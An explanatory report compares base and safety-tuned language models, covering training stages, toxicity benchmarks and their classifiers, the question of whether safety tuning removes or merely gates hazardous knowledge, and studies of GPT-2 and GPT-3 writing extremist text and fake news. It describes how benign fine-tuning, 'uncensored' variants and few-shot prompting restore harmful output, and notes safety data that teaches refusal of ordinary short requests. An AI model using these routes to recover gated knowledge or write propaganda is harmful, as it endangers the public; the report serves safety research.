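# Harmful output and hazardous knowledge in base and safety-tuned language models

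## Base models, safety-tuned models and four kinds of measurement

A large language model writes text one small piece at a time, choosing each piece based on everything before it. Developers build one in two broad phases. They first train it only to predict what comes next in an enormous body of text, much of it from the web, which produces a base model. They then train the base model to act as an assistant that follows instructions and, in nearly every model released to the public, declines harmful ones. A base model trained this way, including to refuse harmful instructions, is called a safety-tuned model. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on safety-tuned models.

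A base model learns insults as well as chemistry from web text, and its training objective doesn't discourage it from producing either. A safety-tuned model is usually polite and usually refuses requests for help with a weapon. The central question in comparing the two is whether safety tuning removes hazardous knowledge from a model or only blocks access to it.

### From prediction to refusal

Before training starts, software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each position, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The training program then calculates a penalty called the cross-entropy loss, −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Barolo (2026), in *From Tokens To Agents*, imagines a model that puts 8% on "participants" and 3% on "students" after the words "The study found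 that". The loss is about 2.5 if the next word is "participants" and about 3.5 if it is "students". The training program adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that make up the model, to reduce the loss, and repeats this over trillions of tokens.

That formula has no term for truth, courtesy or safety. Correctly predicting a slur in the training text lowers the loss, just as correctly predicting the next line of a proof does. As Barolo notes, base models therefore reproduce the patterns in their data indiscriminately, including misinformation and toxicity.

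Next comes instruction tuning, which uses the same loss but trains the model on requests paired with good answers. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) set the pattern for the field in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They hired 40 contractors and tuned OpenAI's base model GPT-3 on demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts. Developers now often use millions of examples, many of them machine-written.

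Demonstrations show a model how to answer but not which of two answers is better. Preference training teaches it to favour the better answer, and the best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The contractors ranked several outputs for the same prompt. Ouyang and colleagues used rankings on 33,000 prompts to train a reward model, a separate network that gives any reply a single score predicting how much people would like it. The language model then wrote replies to another 31,000 prompts, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm shifted its weights towards replies that scored well, which produced InstructGPT. A later method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), skips the reward model and adjusts the weights using pairs of preferred and rejected replies.

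InstructGPT followed instructions far better than GPT-3, but OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) acknowledged that such models may also be easier to misuse, and called reliable refusal an open research problem. Safety tuning tries to solve that problem by applying the same training methods to different data. In *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), for instance, researchers fine-tuned models on safety data and then sampled several answers to each harmful prompt. Where the samples included both a refusal and an unsafe answer, they made a preference pair with the refusal as the preferred answer. They also mixed in ordinary instruction data, because the safety data alone paired short task requests almost only with refusals and so was likely to teach a model to refuse short requests.

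Developers do not keep strictly to this logical order of prediction, instructions, preferences and refusals. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) covers the best-documented recent case, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, and describes their training down to the individual datasets. The base phase had three parts: pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, "midtraining" on 100 billion tokens of selected material, and training on long documents. The reasoning models then went through instruction tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning. Safety training had no separate stage. The team included safety examples in the instruction-tuning data, where they made up about 90,000 of the 2.27 million examples (4%) for the smaller reasoning model. On the team's safety measure, the larger model scored 64.8 after instruction tuning, 65.3 after DPO and 68.8 after reinforcement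 learning, and it reached 83.6 only when the team ran the reinforcement learning for longer.

Other developers order the training stages differently. *Represented but misread* (2026) lists the public checkpoints (saved copies of a model at some point in training) for several families. Apertus 1.5, for example, goes through reinforcement learning before DPO and ends with a further alignment stage, while one Olmo 3 variant goes from base model to reinforcement learning with no instruction tuning. *Safety Mid-Training* (2026) moves safety data ahead of instruction tuning and reports safer base models before any assistant training. The label "base" is therefore weaker evidence than it was in 2020 that a model has had no instruction or safety training. The Olmo team deliberately put instruction data into midtraining, and ordinary web text now contains plenty of assistant dialogue.

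### One request, several continuations

In 2022 OpenAI published a comparison of how GPT-3 and InstructGPT responded to a harmless request to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old in a few sentences. GPT-3 responded with four similar requests, about gravity, relativity, the big bang and evolution. InstructGPT began to explain that people went to the moon.

GPT-3's output is a sensible prediction, even though it looks like a malfunction. On the web, a line like the prompt often appears in a list of exercises. It could also be the title of a forum thread, likely followed by a username, a parent's attempt at an explanation, and a reply that disagrees with it. Or it could come from a page of questions and answers, in which case the base model answers. Repeated runs on the same prompt can produce different continuations. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling the Misuse Potential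 of Base Large Language Models via In-Context Learning*, list the behaviors they observed in base models: repeating the question, inventing further questions, adding background, or answering in a way that people do not much like.

The layout of the prompt strongly affects which of these happens. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) gave base models a Reddit thread with its title, opening post and replies, ending with the name of the next speaker, and the models wrote that person's post. When given a chatbot transcript that ended at the user's label, they wrote the human's next message, because a base model has no fixed role in a conversation.

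Throughout tuning, developers use a chat template, a fixed format with special markers for where the developer's instructions, the user's turn and the assistant's turn begin and end. The tuned model learns to write after the marker that opens the assistant's turn and to stop when the turn is over. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) points out that base models have not been trained to follow templates or take turns. An evaluator who gives a base model and a tuned model identical text may therefore not be giving them the same test.

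Evaluators usually get a base model to answer requests through few-shot prompting. They put a few worked examples in the prompt, each a request with its answer, and the model continues the pattern. In a study by Ouyang and colleagues, labellers preferred InstructGPT's outputs to those of plain GPT-3 85% of the time, but to those of few-shot GPT-3 only 71% of the time, so the examples narrowed the gap without changing GPT-3's weights. Few-shot prompting is one form of elicitation, which covers any method of getting a model to show what it knows or can do. A weak result from a base model may only mean that the elicitation was weak.

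### Base, helpful-only, pre-mitigation

Some developers also make helpful-only models, which they tune to follow instructions but not to refuse. They use these mainly to test for dangerous capabilities, since a refusal reveals little about what a model could have answered. Outsiders seldom get to use helpful-only models, but they can study models with open weights, meaning parameters that a developer publishes for anyone to download, run and modify. They cannot always compare a base model with its tuned version, though, because some developers publish only the tuned one. Ettinger and colleagues note, for example, that Qwen 3 32B, a widely used Chinese model, has no public base version.

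Company reports also use the term "pre-mitigation model", which describes a model's role in an evaluation, though readers easily take it for a synonym of "base model" or "helpful-only model". *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) defines it as a model with no safety measures that refuses nothing and is at least as capable as the released version on uncontroversial topics. Base models usually fail the capability requirement because they follow instructions badly, and some refuse requests. A helpful-only model can fill the role, but the extra training that produces it has effects beyond removing refusals. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that a helpful-only version of OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 7% on a test of misaligned answers before the experiment began, apparently as a side effect of the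 helpful-only training.

A developer who trains for helpfulness and refusal in one run, as the Olmo team did, has no pre-mitigation checkpoint that follows instructions but has seen no safety data. Bowen and colleagues argue that such a developer must build a helpful-only model specially for the evaluation. Some developers use less precise labels. Bowen and colleagues found that models Meta tested "without guardrails" still refused some requests, and that Anthropic had not defined how often its "low-refusal" models refused. A "pre-mitigation" model may also have been trained on filtered data. OpenAI's *Deep research system card* (2025), on an agent that searches the web and writes reports, lists the filtering of harmful pretraining data among its mitigations.

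### Four quantities

Claims that one model is "more harmful" than another usually rest on one of four measurements, and these can move independently.

The toxicity rate is the share of outputs that a classifier, a separate program that detects abuse, scores above a set threshold for abusive or hateful language. Compliance means attempting to do what a harmful request asks, regardless of the quality of the attempt. Refusal means declining or giving a deliberately uninformative reply. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) reports compliance as a response rate on a set of harmful queries. Actionability is how far a harmful answer would help someone carry out the harm, and measuring it requires a grader with a scoring guide. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4 mark answers from 1 to 5 on relevance, clarity, factuality, depth and detail. Hazardous knowledge means facts stored in a model that are relevant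 to serious harm. Testers usually measure it with safer proxy questions, such as those in the multiple-choice Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP).

Toxicity rate and compliance describe propensity, or what a model tends to do, while knowledge concerns the information it has available. Some developers report the two separately. For example, xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) tests behaviour under malicious use in one part and dual-use capabilities in another. Actionability depends on both, because a model can give a useful harmful answer only if it tries to answer and has the necessary knowledge.

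Toxicity and actionability are the easiest pair to distinguish. A polite, well-spelled email that persuades a pensioner to hand over bank details is useful to a fraudster but scores close to zero on a toxicity classifier. If a base model responds to a question about picking locks with a paragraph of swearing, the output scores high but contains no usable information. Toxicity scores can also diverge from compliance. A classifier may well flag a refusal in which the model quotes the offending word while explaining why it won't write a racist post.

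Compliance and actionability diverge most often in base models. These models rarely refuse, but Wang and colleagues found that they sometimes answer "I don't know" or give a simplistic answer. A judge who only checks for refusals will count both as successes for the attacker. The two measures can also diverge in the newest tuned models, whose developers no longer aim only for refusal. OpenAI, in its 2026 safety overview of GPT-6 Astra, reports progress on "safely completing" unsafe requests. A reply that engages with a dangerous question but leaves out the dangerous part might be scored as compliance on a crude scale, though its actionability is low.

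Tests of OpenAI's deep research agent illustrate the difference between compliance and knowledge. On long written questions about creating biological threats, the pre-mitigation model, without web access, scored above 20% in every category. The post-mitigation models scored 0% on every physical step because they refused to answer. On 350 multiple-choice questions about troubleshooting virology experiments, however, the pre-mitigation version scored 62% and the post-mitigation version 55%. Both could browse the web on that test, so the scores do not reflect only what the weights contain, but a model that had lost its knowledge of biology would be unlikely to score so close to the pre-mitigation version.

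In the same document, models compared better with humans on tests of knowledge than on a test of practical help. Every model beat the average human baseline on the virology questions. But when testers asked for open-ended repairs to faulty laboratory protocols, the best score was 28%, against 42% for the median expert. The question sets differ, so the contrast is only suggestive. Still, picking the right answer from a list is easier than producing it unprompted, and someone following a protocol needs to be able to produce it.

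### Removal and gating

Gating means blocking the expression of knowledge that remains in the weights. Removal means changing a model so that recovering the knowledge takes about as many examples or as much computing time as teaching it anew. A single conversation cannot distinguish them, since a gated model and one that lacks the knowledge can both return an empty answer. They can be distinguished by measuring *C*<sub>recover</sub>, the number of examples or amount of computing time needed to bring a tuned model back to its old score on the material, and *C*<sub>teach</sub>, the amount needed to bring a comparable model that never saw the material up to that score. A ratio *C*<sub>recover</sub>/*C*<sub>teach</sub> near 1 indicates removal, and a ratio near 0 indicates gating.

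Research on unlearning, which tries to make a model forget specific data, shows why behaviour alone is a poor guide to what a model knows. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) gives the usual criterion for success, which is that the model behaves like one retrained from scratch without the targeted data. The paper also shows that fine-tuning on harmless data that does not overlap with the targeted content can bring that content back. Content that returns this way must have remained in the weights after unlearning.

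*Erase or Hide* (2025) examines neurons inside the network to distinguish erased knowledge from hidden knowledge. A model can become less likely to state a fact because the neurons that promoted it have weakened, or because other neurons now suppress it while the original ones remain unchanged. Existing unlearning methods tended to produce the second effect, even though they were designed to erase knowledge. Safety tuning, by contrast, rewards refusal and sets no target for what the weights should retain.

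There is an older argument for expecting tuning to gate knowledge rather than destroy it. OpenAI described the tuning of GPT-3 as "unlocking" abilities the model already had, since tuning used less than 2% of the computing power and data of pretraining and could teach little new. But this argument is about adding knowledge and doesn't necessarily apply to destroying it, which may take less computing power and data.

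The word "gating" can also mislead if it suggests a separate, removable part. Some products do have such parts, such as filters that screen a model's inputs and outputs, and these are not included in published weights. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, stresses that tuning, by contrast, changes the same weights that hold a model's knowledge and skills, and so may alter more than the refusals. The effect also need not be all or nothing. *Understanding Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Mode Connectivity* (2026) examines successive points along the straight line between a model's original weights and its weights after unlearning. Word-for-word recall of the targeted text faded early along that line, and knowledge of its content faded later.

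## How often base and tuned models produce toxic text

Toxic text was one of the first harmful outputs that researchers measured at scale in language models, because a classifier can score thousands of samples without a human reading them. In most direct comparisons, base models produce toxic text more often than their safety-tuned versions. The gap ranges from almost nothing to a factor of eleven, depending on the tuning data, the prompts and how testers count toxic outputs.

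### From a sentence to a score

Much of this research uses a dataset that Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) introduced in *RealToxicityPrompts*. They took sentences from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and scored each one with Perspective API, a free service from Google's Jigsaw unit. Perspective rates the toxicity of a text from 0 to 1, and defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and would probably make people leave a discussion.

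Toxic sentences are fairly rare online, so the team drew 25,000 sentences from each quarter of the toxicity scale, 100,000 in all. They cut every sentence in half and used the first half, about 12 tokens long on average, as the prompt. Perspective then scored each prompt on its own. About 22,000 prompts scored 0.5 or more and counted as toxic, and the other 77,000 or so counted as non-toxic.

A model receives a prompt and writes up to 20 more tokens, sampling each from the more likely candidates in proportion to their probabilities. One continuation therefore reveals little about the model, so Gehman and colleagues drew 25 for each prompt, scored them for toxicity and reported two figures. The expected maximum toxicity is the highest of the 25 scores, averaged over all prompts. The toxicity probability is the share of prompts with at least one score of 0.5 or higher.

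Both figures describe the worst output in a batch, so they can be high even when toxic outputs are rare. If each sample has a probability *p* of being toxic, independently of the others, the chance that *k* samples include at least one toxic text is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>. With 25 samples, that chance is about 40% when 2% of samples are toxic and about 14% when 0.6% are. The formula also makes differences between models look smaller near the top of the scale. A model with 20% toxic samples has a toxicity probability of 99.6%, compared with 79% for a model with 6%, although the first produces toxic samples more than three times as often.

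### The early base models

Gehman and colleagues tested five base models that are now mainly of historical interest. Prompted with only a start-of-text marker, GPT-2 had an expected maximum toxicity of 0.44 over 25 samples and 0.65 over 100, an increase due only to the larger number of samples. GPT-2 produced at least one toxic text in 33% of the 25-sample batches, which works out to about 1.6% of individual samples.

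Prompting sharply raised the toxicity probability. GPT-2's was 48% on non-toxic prompts and 88% on toxic ones. GPT-3's was about the same, at 50% and 87%, although the model is more than a thousand times larger.

The result for non-toxic prompts is less alarming than it sounds, because more than a third of those prompts are openings of sentences that later turned toxic. Half of the 100,000 full sentences were toxic, but only 22,000 of the prompts were. Some of the non-toxic prompts also make a toxic continuation likely. Among the prompts that led all five models to produce toxic text, Gehman and colleagues found that the innocuous ones tended to contain an opening quotation mark or the start of a stock phrase, such as "full of".

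Differences between base models seem to come largely from their training data. Zhang, Roller and colleagues (2022), in *OPT*, ran 10,000 of the prompts through OPT-175B, a base model that Meta built to match GPT-3. It was more likely to continue them with toxic text than either Davinci, the largest GPT-3 model, or Google's PaLM. The team suspected that unmoderated social media text in the pretraining data, including many Reddit threads, had made the model more familiar with toxic language. OPT-175B was also better than Davinci at recognising racist and sexist statements, as one would expect if familiarity were the cause. But the team thought OpenAI might have added safety controls to the public version of Davinci, in which case the comparison was not purely between base models.

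Gehman and colleagues tested the influence of training data more directly by continuing GPT-2's pretraining on either non-toxic or toxic web documents. The model's toxicity probability on non-toxic prompts fell from 48% to 23% with the non-toxic documents and rose to 77% with the toxic ones. Neither version was trained to refuse requests or follow instructions.

### The same models before and after tuning

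Isolating the effect of tuning requires comparing a tuned model with its own base version. Hawkins, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024) made this comparison for small open models from Meta and Google in *The effect of fine-tuning on language model toxicity*. They also tested Microsoft's Phi models, which have no public base versions.

The study used 2,400 prompts. A thousand were a random sample of RealToxicityPrompts, and another thousand were prompts from that dataset that Perspective had scored above 0.75 for "severe toxicity". The remaining 400 targeted race, gender, age and religion, with 100 for each. Every model wrote one continuation per prompt, of up to 50 tokens, always taking the most probable next token. An openly available hate-speech classifier based on RoBERTa, an older language model, then scored the output, and anything above 0.5 counted as toxic. This classifier detects abuse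 aimed at a group because of a characteristic such as ethnicity or religion. Perspective scores rudeness more generally, which partly explains why the rates are so much lower than in the 2020 study.

In a second experiment, Hawkins and colleagues trained the developers' tuned models a little further on Dolly, a set of 15,000 ordinary instructions and answers from the software company Databricks. Dolly contains no deliberately toxic material. The table shows the share of the 2,400 outputs that the classifier labeled toxic.

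| Model | Base | Tuned by its developer | Tuned further on Dolly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 9.2% | 6.3% | 5.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.8% | 4.1% | 7.3% |
| Gemma-2B | 5.0% | 1.1% | 8.8% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 6.6% | 0.6% | 6.0% |
| Phi-3-mini | no public base | 3.5% | 6.6% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | no public base | 3.9% | 6.4% |

The developers' tuning lowered the total number of toxic outputs in all four families with a public base model. In Llama-2, the entire improvement came from the severe prompts, where toxic outputs fell from 152 to 78. On the other 1,400 prompts, they rose from 68 to 72. The tuned Llama-2 did worse than its base on the random prompts (2.8% against 2.2%), on race (12% against 11%) and on gender (15% against 7%). Tuned Llama-3.1 did worse than its base on religion (9% against 4%). Chance could explain any of these reversals, since the largest amounts to eight prompts, but they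 show that the total can fall without progress on milder prompts.

Training on Dolly then undid most of the gain in three of the four families. Gemma-2B ended up more toxic than its base model. Hawkins and colleagues suggest two possible reasons. The model may forget its safety tuning, in which case its toxicity rate should drift back towards the base model's. Or it may learn patterns from the new data, in which case different models trained on the same data should converge on a similar rate.

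The table fits both accounts about equally well. Llama-3.1 and Gemma-2-2B finished within about half a percentage point of their base models, which is consistent with forgetting, but Gemma-2B finished almost four points above its base model and Llama-2 finished well below its own. The six models' rates ranged from 0.6% to 6.3% at the start and from 5.8% to 8.8% at the end, which looks like convergence. But the base models' rates are also close together, so a return to base rates would look much the same.

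Hawkins and colleagues found equally uneven results among models that other people had modified. For each developer-tuned model, they tested two popular variants from Hugging Face, a site for sharing open models. An "uncensored" Llama-2 produced toxic text for 10.0% of prompts, slightly above the base model's rate. A variant of Gemma-2-2B that its maker had altered to refuse less often did so for 0.8%, barely more than the 0.6% of the version it came from. At least in that model, reducing refusals evidently did not have to make toxic text much more common.

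Some variants were adapted for purposes with no obvious connection to safety. On the severe prompts, a version of Llama-3.1 adapted for German produced toxic text less often than the original (5.7% against 7.2%), while one adapted for Chinese produced it more often (10.2%). None of the variants came with published safety results, so a person downloading one would not have known whether it produced toxic text more or less often than the original.

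Kini, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?*, found a similar side effect in reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem in steps before answering. They compared these models with the instruction-tuned models they came from, using about 1,200 toxic prompts from RealToxicityPrompts. The average toxicity score was 17.7% for the instruction-tuned models, 41.9% for models trained to imitate worked reasoning, and 31.4% for those trained by reinforcement learning. Telling the models to avoid toxic content lowered the instruction-tuned models' score to 13.5%, but the models that had imitated worked reasoning still scored 40.9%. The team scored only the final answers, so the extra toxicity did not come from the reasoning text. They did not test base models, so it is unclear whether the reasoning models had returned to the base models' level of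 toxicity or exceeded it.

### Why one study found almost no effect

Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024), in *More RLHF, More Trust?*, tuned four base models and found that toxicity hardly changed. They used three sizes of Pythia, a family of open research models, and Meta's Llama-7B. Their data came from Anthropic's public "helpful and harmless" dataset, which has a preferred and a rejected reply for each prompt. They first trained the models to imitate about 100,000 preferred replies and then applied either RLHF or DPO.

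Toxicity was measured as the highest Perspective score among five samples for each prompt. This expected maximum rose slightly after the imitation stage and fell slightly after preference training, and the net change was probably within the margin of error. The pattern was the same for toxic and non-toxic prompts, and when the instructions encouraged toxic language. Weak training probably doesn't explain the small change, because the same runs more than doubled how often the models agreed with stereotyped statements about social groups.

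The dataset is a better explanation. Li and colleagues ran Perspective on the replies and found that 5.7% of the preferred ones scored above 0.5 for toxicity, compared with 8.6% of the rejected ones. A preferred reply could still be toxic because it only had to be better than the rejected one. Imitating these replies taught the models some toxic language, and preference training then pushed them from fairly toxic text towards slightly less toxic text. By contrast, Meta and Google say they worked to reduce toxicity in the models that Hawkins and colleagues tested. Training a model to be helpful also doesn't always make it civil. When Ouyang and colleagues told InstructGPT to write toxic text, it wrote more than GPT-3 did.

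The two studies also measured toxicity differently. Li and colleagues averaged the toxicity of the worst of five samples, whereas Hawkins and colleagues counted how often the single most probable output was toxic. A model's most probable output could become less toxic without its worst sample improving.

A third comparison suggests that the data mattered more than the metric. Zhang, Mash'Al and Wu (2026), in *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models*, tested models that Meta and Mistral had tuned, but they used Perspective, expected maximum toxicity and prompts from the same benchmark suite as Li and colleagues. They still found a large gap between base and tuned models. On toxic prompts, expected maximum toxicity was 0.84 for base Llama 3.1 8B and 0.56 for the tuned version, and 0.86 and 0.66 for Mistral 7B.

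Their toxicity probabilities differ even more between prompt types. On non-toxic prompts, tuning cut the probability from 20% to 3% for Llama and from 22% to 5% for Mistral. On toxic prompts, it fell proportionally less, from 99% to 63% for Llama and from 99.5% to 79% for Mistral. The base models were already near 100% on toxic prompts, so the change per sample may have been larger than these figures suggest. The paper describes this measure as an average toxicity score, but that cannot be right, because an average of 99% would exceed the expected maximum of 0.84. The figure is more likely the share of prompts with at least one toxic output. The study is newer than the models it tested, which date from 2023 and 2024.

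In *PolygloToxicityPrompts*, Jain, Kumar and colleagues (2024) tested 62 models on web text in 17 languages. Instruction tuning and preference training both lowered toxicity, but the choice of preference method made no significant difference. Average toxicity scores ranged from 0.078 for a tuned Llama-2 model to 0.328 for a Pythia base model. These two models come from different families, so tuning alone doesn't explain the gap. Jain and colleagues suspected that one small model had a low score only because it wrote short, poor continuations, which averaged 96 characters compared with 524 for GPT-3.5.

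Different metrics can even rank two models in opposite orders. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues, 2023) gives new toxicity scores for outputs from HELM, a widely used model benchmark. On toxic prompts, an instruction-tuned version of OpenAI's small Babbage model produced toxic text more often than the base version, at 9.5% against 8.3%. But the tuned version's expected maximum toxicity, which measures how toxic the worst outputs are, was lower, at 0.308 against 0.347.

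The choice of prompts can affect the measured rate of toxic output more than tuning does. Tuned Llama-3.1-8B gave toxic outputs for 4.1% of the prompts that Hawkins and colleagues used. *Cleansing the Artificial Mind* (2026) reports 39.5% for the same model on prompts from ToxiGen, a set of machine-written statements about minority groups, which the paper used as a stress test. That tenfold difference is far bigger than the gap between most base models and their tuned versions. Comparing a base model's rate from one paper with a tuned model's rate from another therefore reveals almost nothing about the effect of tuning.

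### What the classifiers measure

Every number so far depends on a classifier. Gehman and colleagues checked Perspective against their own reading of 100 human-written documents and 100 GPT-2 outputs. They agreed with it on 88% of the human text but 80% of the GPT-2 text. An error rate that high matters when the models being compared differ by three percentage points.

Perspective's errors also follow patterns. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau et al., 2026) reviewed 241 papers that used or studied the tool. Perspective too readily gives high scores to African-American English, LGBTQ+ content and reclaimed slurs. In early tests, it rated "I am a gay man" as toxic. It also misses hatred expressed politely or by implication. One abusive word scored 0.97 in English and 0.10 in Hindi.

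Classifier bias probably does not cancel out when testers compare a base model with its tuned version, because it affects the two differently. Base models imitate the whole range of web writing, including dialect and casual swearing, while tuned models mostly write in standard, polite prose. A classifier that reacts to vocabulary will overstate the toxicity of the base model and may miss a prejudiced answer from the tuned one. The measured gap may therefore be wider than the real one.

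Another problem is that Perspective scores a passage without information about the speaker or the preceding text. Hartmann and colleagues note that it labels counterspeech (replies that argue against hatred) as hateful. It may also mislabel refusals that quote an insult. Unlike the previous problem, this error makes tuning look less effective than it is.

Zhang, Mash'Al and Wu found that the kind of toxicity in a prompt, such as profanity or insults, often carried over into the response, so a base model's high score on toxic prompts partly reflects the tester's choice of prompts. Results on non-toxic prompts are a better guide to what an ordinary user would see. Toxic prompts are more useful for estimating how far a hostile user could lead the model.

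The scores are also harder to interpret than they look. Gehman and colleagues treated a score of 0.5 as a 50% probability that a text was toxic. But according to Hartmann and colleagues, Jigsaw had normalised the scores on a collection that was half toxic, a proportion not found in any real body of text. A threshold of 0.5 is therefore a convention. Some developers have also used Perspective to filter toxic text out of their training data, so the same errors can affect both a model's training and its evaluation.

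Jigsaw also retrained Perspective repeatedly, often without telling users. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the original RealToxicityPrompts in February 2023, the number of prompts rated toxic fell from 21,744 to 11,676, although the text was unchanged. The score for a line about Semen Padang, an Indonesian football club, fell from 0.87 to 0.01, evidently because the old version had scored the name as toxic. Many of these changes were improvements, but they made old and new results incomparable. When the team rescored the outputs of the 37 models in HELM, one OpenAI model moved from 35th to 23rd in the ranking by share of toxic outputs.

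Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* sets 31 December 2026 as the last day of Perspective, the tool that produced the GPT-2 figures. After that, researchers will not be able to use it to score a new model's output. They can still compare a new classifier with Perspective on 5.9 million existing texts, because Hartmann and colleagues have published its scores for them. The classifier that Hawkins and colleagues used will still be usable on new output from both base and tuned models, because anyone can download a fixed copy.

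## Propaganda and fake news written by GPT-2 and GPT-3

Toxicity classifiers miss polite propaganda, so researchers who worried about it read machine-written articles themselves or showed them to other people. Most used GPT-2 and GPT-3 as base models, without safety tuning.

These studies bear on three separate claims: that the text is fluent enough to pass as human writing, that it persuades readers, and that it changes what propagandists can do. People often cite the studies together as evidence of a single danger, but fluent text may persuade nobody, and persuasive text is of little use to a propagandist who cannot get it in front of an audience.

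### The staged release of GPT-2

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019 but published only the smallest of its four versions, with 124 million parameters. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) explains that the company feared people would use the larger versions to write fake news, impersonate others by email and automate abuse on social media. OpenAI released the 355-million version in May, the 774-million version in August and the full model, with 1.5 billion parameters, in November. Spreading the releases over nine months gave staff and outside partners time to study the smaller models before the larger ones came out. OpenAI also hoped that the public would get used to distrusting what it read in the meantime.

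Meanwhile, Solaiman and colleagues monitored websites and anonymous forums with a history of spreading disinformation or organising hate movements. They found people discussing how to misuse GPT-2 but no sign that anyone was building a tool to do it. The discussion had died down by mid-May, and the participants showed little understanding of machine learning. The team attributed the interest to press coverage of the launch. This kind of monitoring mostly catches amateurs, though. The team acknowledged that it could say little about state-sponsored groups, which had the most resources and motive. It also acknowledged that several governments had already experimented with GPT-2 and other language models.

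Withholding the largest model also became less effective over time. Students in Munich and at Brown University independently replicated GPT-2, and the Brown group published its version. Solaiman and colleagues concluded that secrecy was no longer workable because a motivated group could rebuild the model from what OpenAI had already described. Staged release remains controversial, though some researchers still recommend it. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) describes how Stability AI tried something similar in 2022 with its image generator, Stable Diffusion, but the weights leaked after 12 days.

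### Extremist writing

One of OpenAI's partners was the Center on Terrorism, Extremism, and Counterterrorism (CTEC) at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies. Its researchers assembled four collections of extremist writing: manifestos by white supremacist attackers, speeches by the leader of the Islamic State, anarchist magazines and books, and Marxist-Leninist works ranging from Lenin to Peru's Shining Path. They fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-2 on each collection, hoping to generate new text that kept the ideology of its sources without copying them.

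CTEC gave every model the same neutral opening phrase, then fed the last sentence of each output back in as the next prompt until it had four linked passages. It collected about 50 of these texts per model. Because ideology is hard to score, the team measured vocabulary. The ten most distinctive terms in each model's output matched the ideology of its sources, while ordinary GPT-2 covered a mix of subjects. Clustering software also grouped the texts largely by ideology. In one of the two clustering analyses, however, a topic consisted mainly of everyday words such as "say", "time" and "make", and CTEC conceded that right-wing extremism did not stand out clearly.

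Matching a movement's vocabulary is fairly easy and doesn't guarantee that a text will express its views. In one text, the model trained on the attackers' manifestos called for the destruction of Christianity for several lines, apparently because one of the manifestos sets out its opponents' arguments in order to rebut them. Still, the tests show that a tuned GPT-2 could write in a movement's style for a few paragraphs. At that stage, CTEC was still planning a survey of whether experts and lay readers could tell the fake texts from real ones.

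GPT-3 made the same exercise much easier because it needed only a few examples in the prompt. CTEC had spent 10 to 12 hours training GPT-2 on manifestos on a modest rented machine, and the resulting model's output sounded like a manifesto whatever the prompt. In *The Radicalization Risks of GPT-3 and Advanced Neural Language Models*, McGuffie and Newhouse (2020) asked GPT-3 for factual answers about extremist groups, answers in the voice of a believer in the QAnon conspiracy theory, threads and recruitment posts in the style of a defunct neo-Nazi forum, and manifestos from several violent movements. They also asked for antisemitic and nationalist comments in Russian, which were understandable but less grammatical than the English.

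McGuffie and Newhouse asked GPT-3, without giving examples, whether the anonymous figure behind QAnon was a military intelligence official, and it replied that there was no evidence for this. When they put three conspiratorial questions and answers at the top of the prompt, GPT-3 answered the same question with a firm yes. The examples changed only the kind of document it was continuing, so neither answer shows how it would respond in another setting.

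McGuffie and Newhouse judged the outputs by reading them and looking for features that earlier research had connected with online radicalisation, such as a strong group identity and the appearance of a large, active movement. To avoid cherry-picking, they published the first or second output for each prompt. But they didn't score the outputs, count the failures or test the texts on other readers, so the study has no error rates and no evidence that anyone would find the texts convincing. They describe the factual answers as generally correct, but one places Dmitry Utkin, a commander of the Russian mercenary company Wagner, in the Russian parliament, where he never held a seat.

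The study's firmest result is that someone with access to GPT-3 no longer needed a large collection of sources, a day of computing or any technical skill to produce extremist text in a new style. McGuffie and Newhouse thought OpenAI's access controls were strong and worried more about copies of the model without them. They recommended a reader survey as a next step.

### How credible readers found the text

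Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues had already begun testing readers in *Defending Against Neural Fake News* (2019). They built Grover, a model with the same architecture as GPT-2, but trained it on 120 gigabytes of news. They divided each article into fields and trained Grover to model them jointly, as *p*(domain, date, authors, headline, body). A user could therefore supply some fields, such as the name of a newspaper and a headline, and have Grover write the rest.

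The team compared four groups of 100 articles: real news, human-written propaganda from known propaganda sites, and Grover's versions of each. Three crowd workers rated every article on a scale of 1 to 3. Grover's news scored lower than real news, but its propaganda scored higher than the human-written propaganda for overall trustworthiness (2.42 versus 2.19).

The raters judged whether an article read as though it came from a trustworthy source. Zellers and colleagues did not ask whether anyone accepted the articles' claims, so that result is better evidence about style than about belief. Grover had learned to write from thousands of news sites, and it probably gave crude propaganda the tone of a professional newsroom. Its articles were less consistent with the headline, date and author it was given, scoring 2.64 against 2.85 for the human propagandists.

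Grover could also be turned into a detector. After training on 5,000 of its own articles, it distinguished its output from human-written news with 92% accuracy, compared with 73% for the best alternative. Zellers and colleagues took this as a reason to publish strong generators. Solaiman and colleagues replied that publication enables misuse as well as defence. They also found that RoBERTa, which is not built to generate text, detected GPT-2 text better than a GPT-2 model of the same size did. In a small trial, CTEC found that Grover missed most of the text from CTEC's extremist versions of GPT-2, although it almost never labelled human writing as machine-written.

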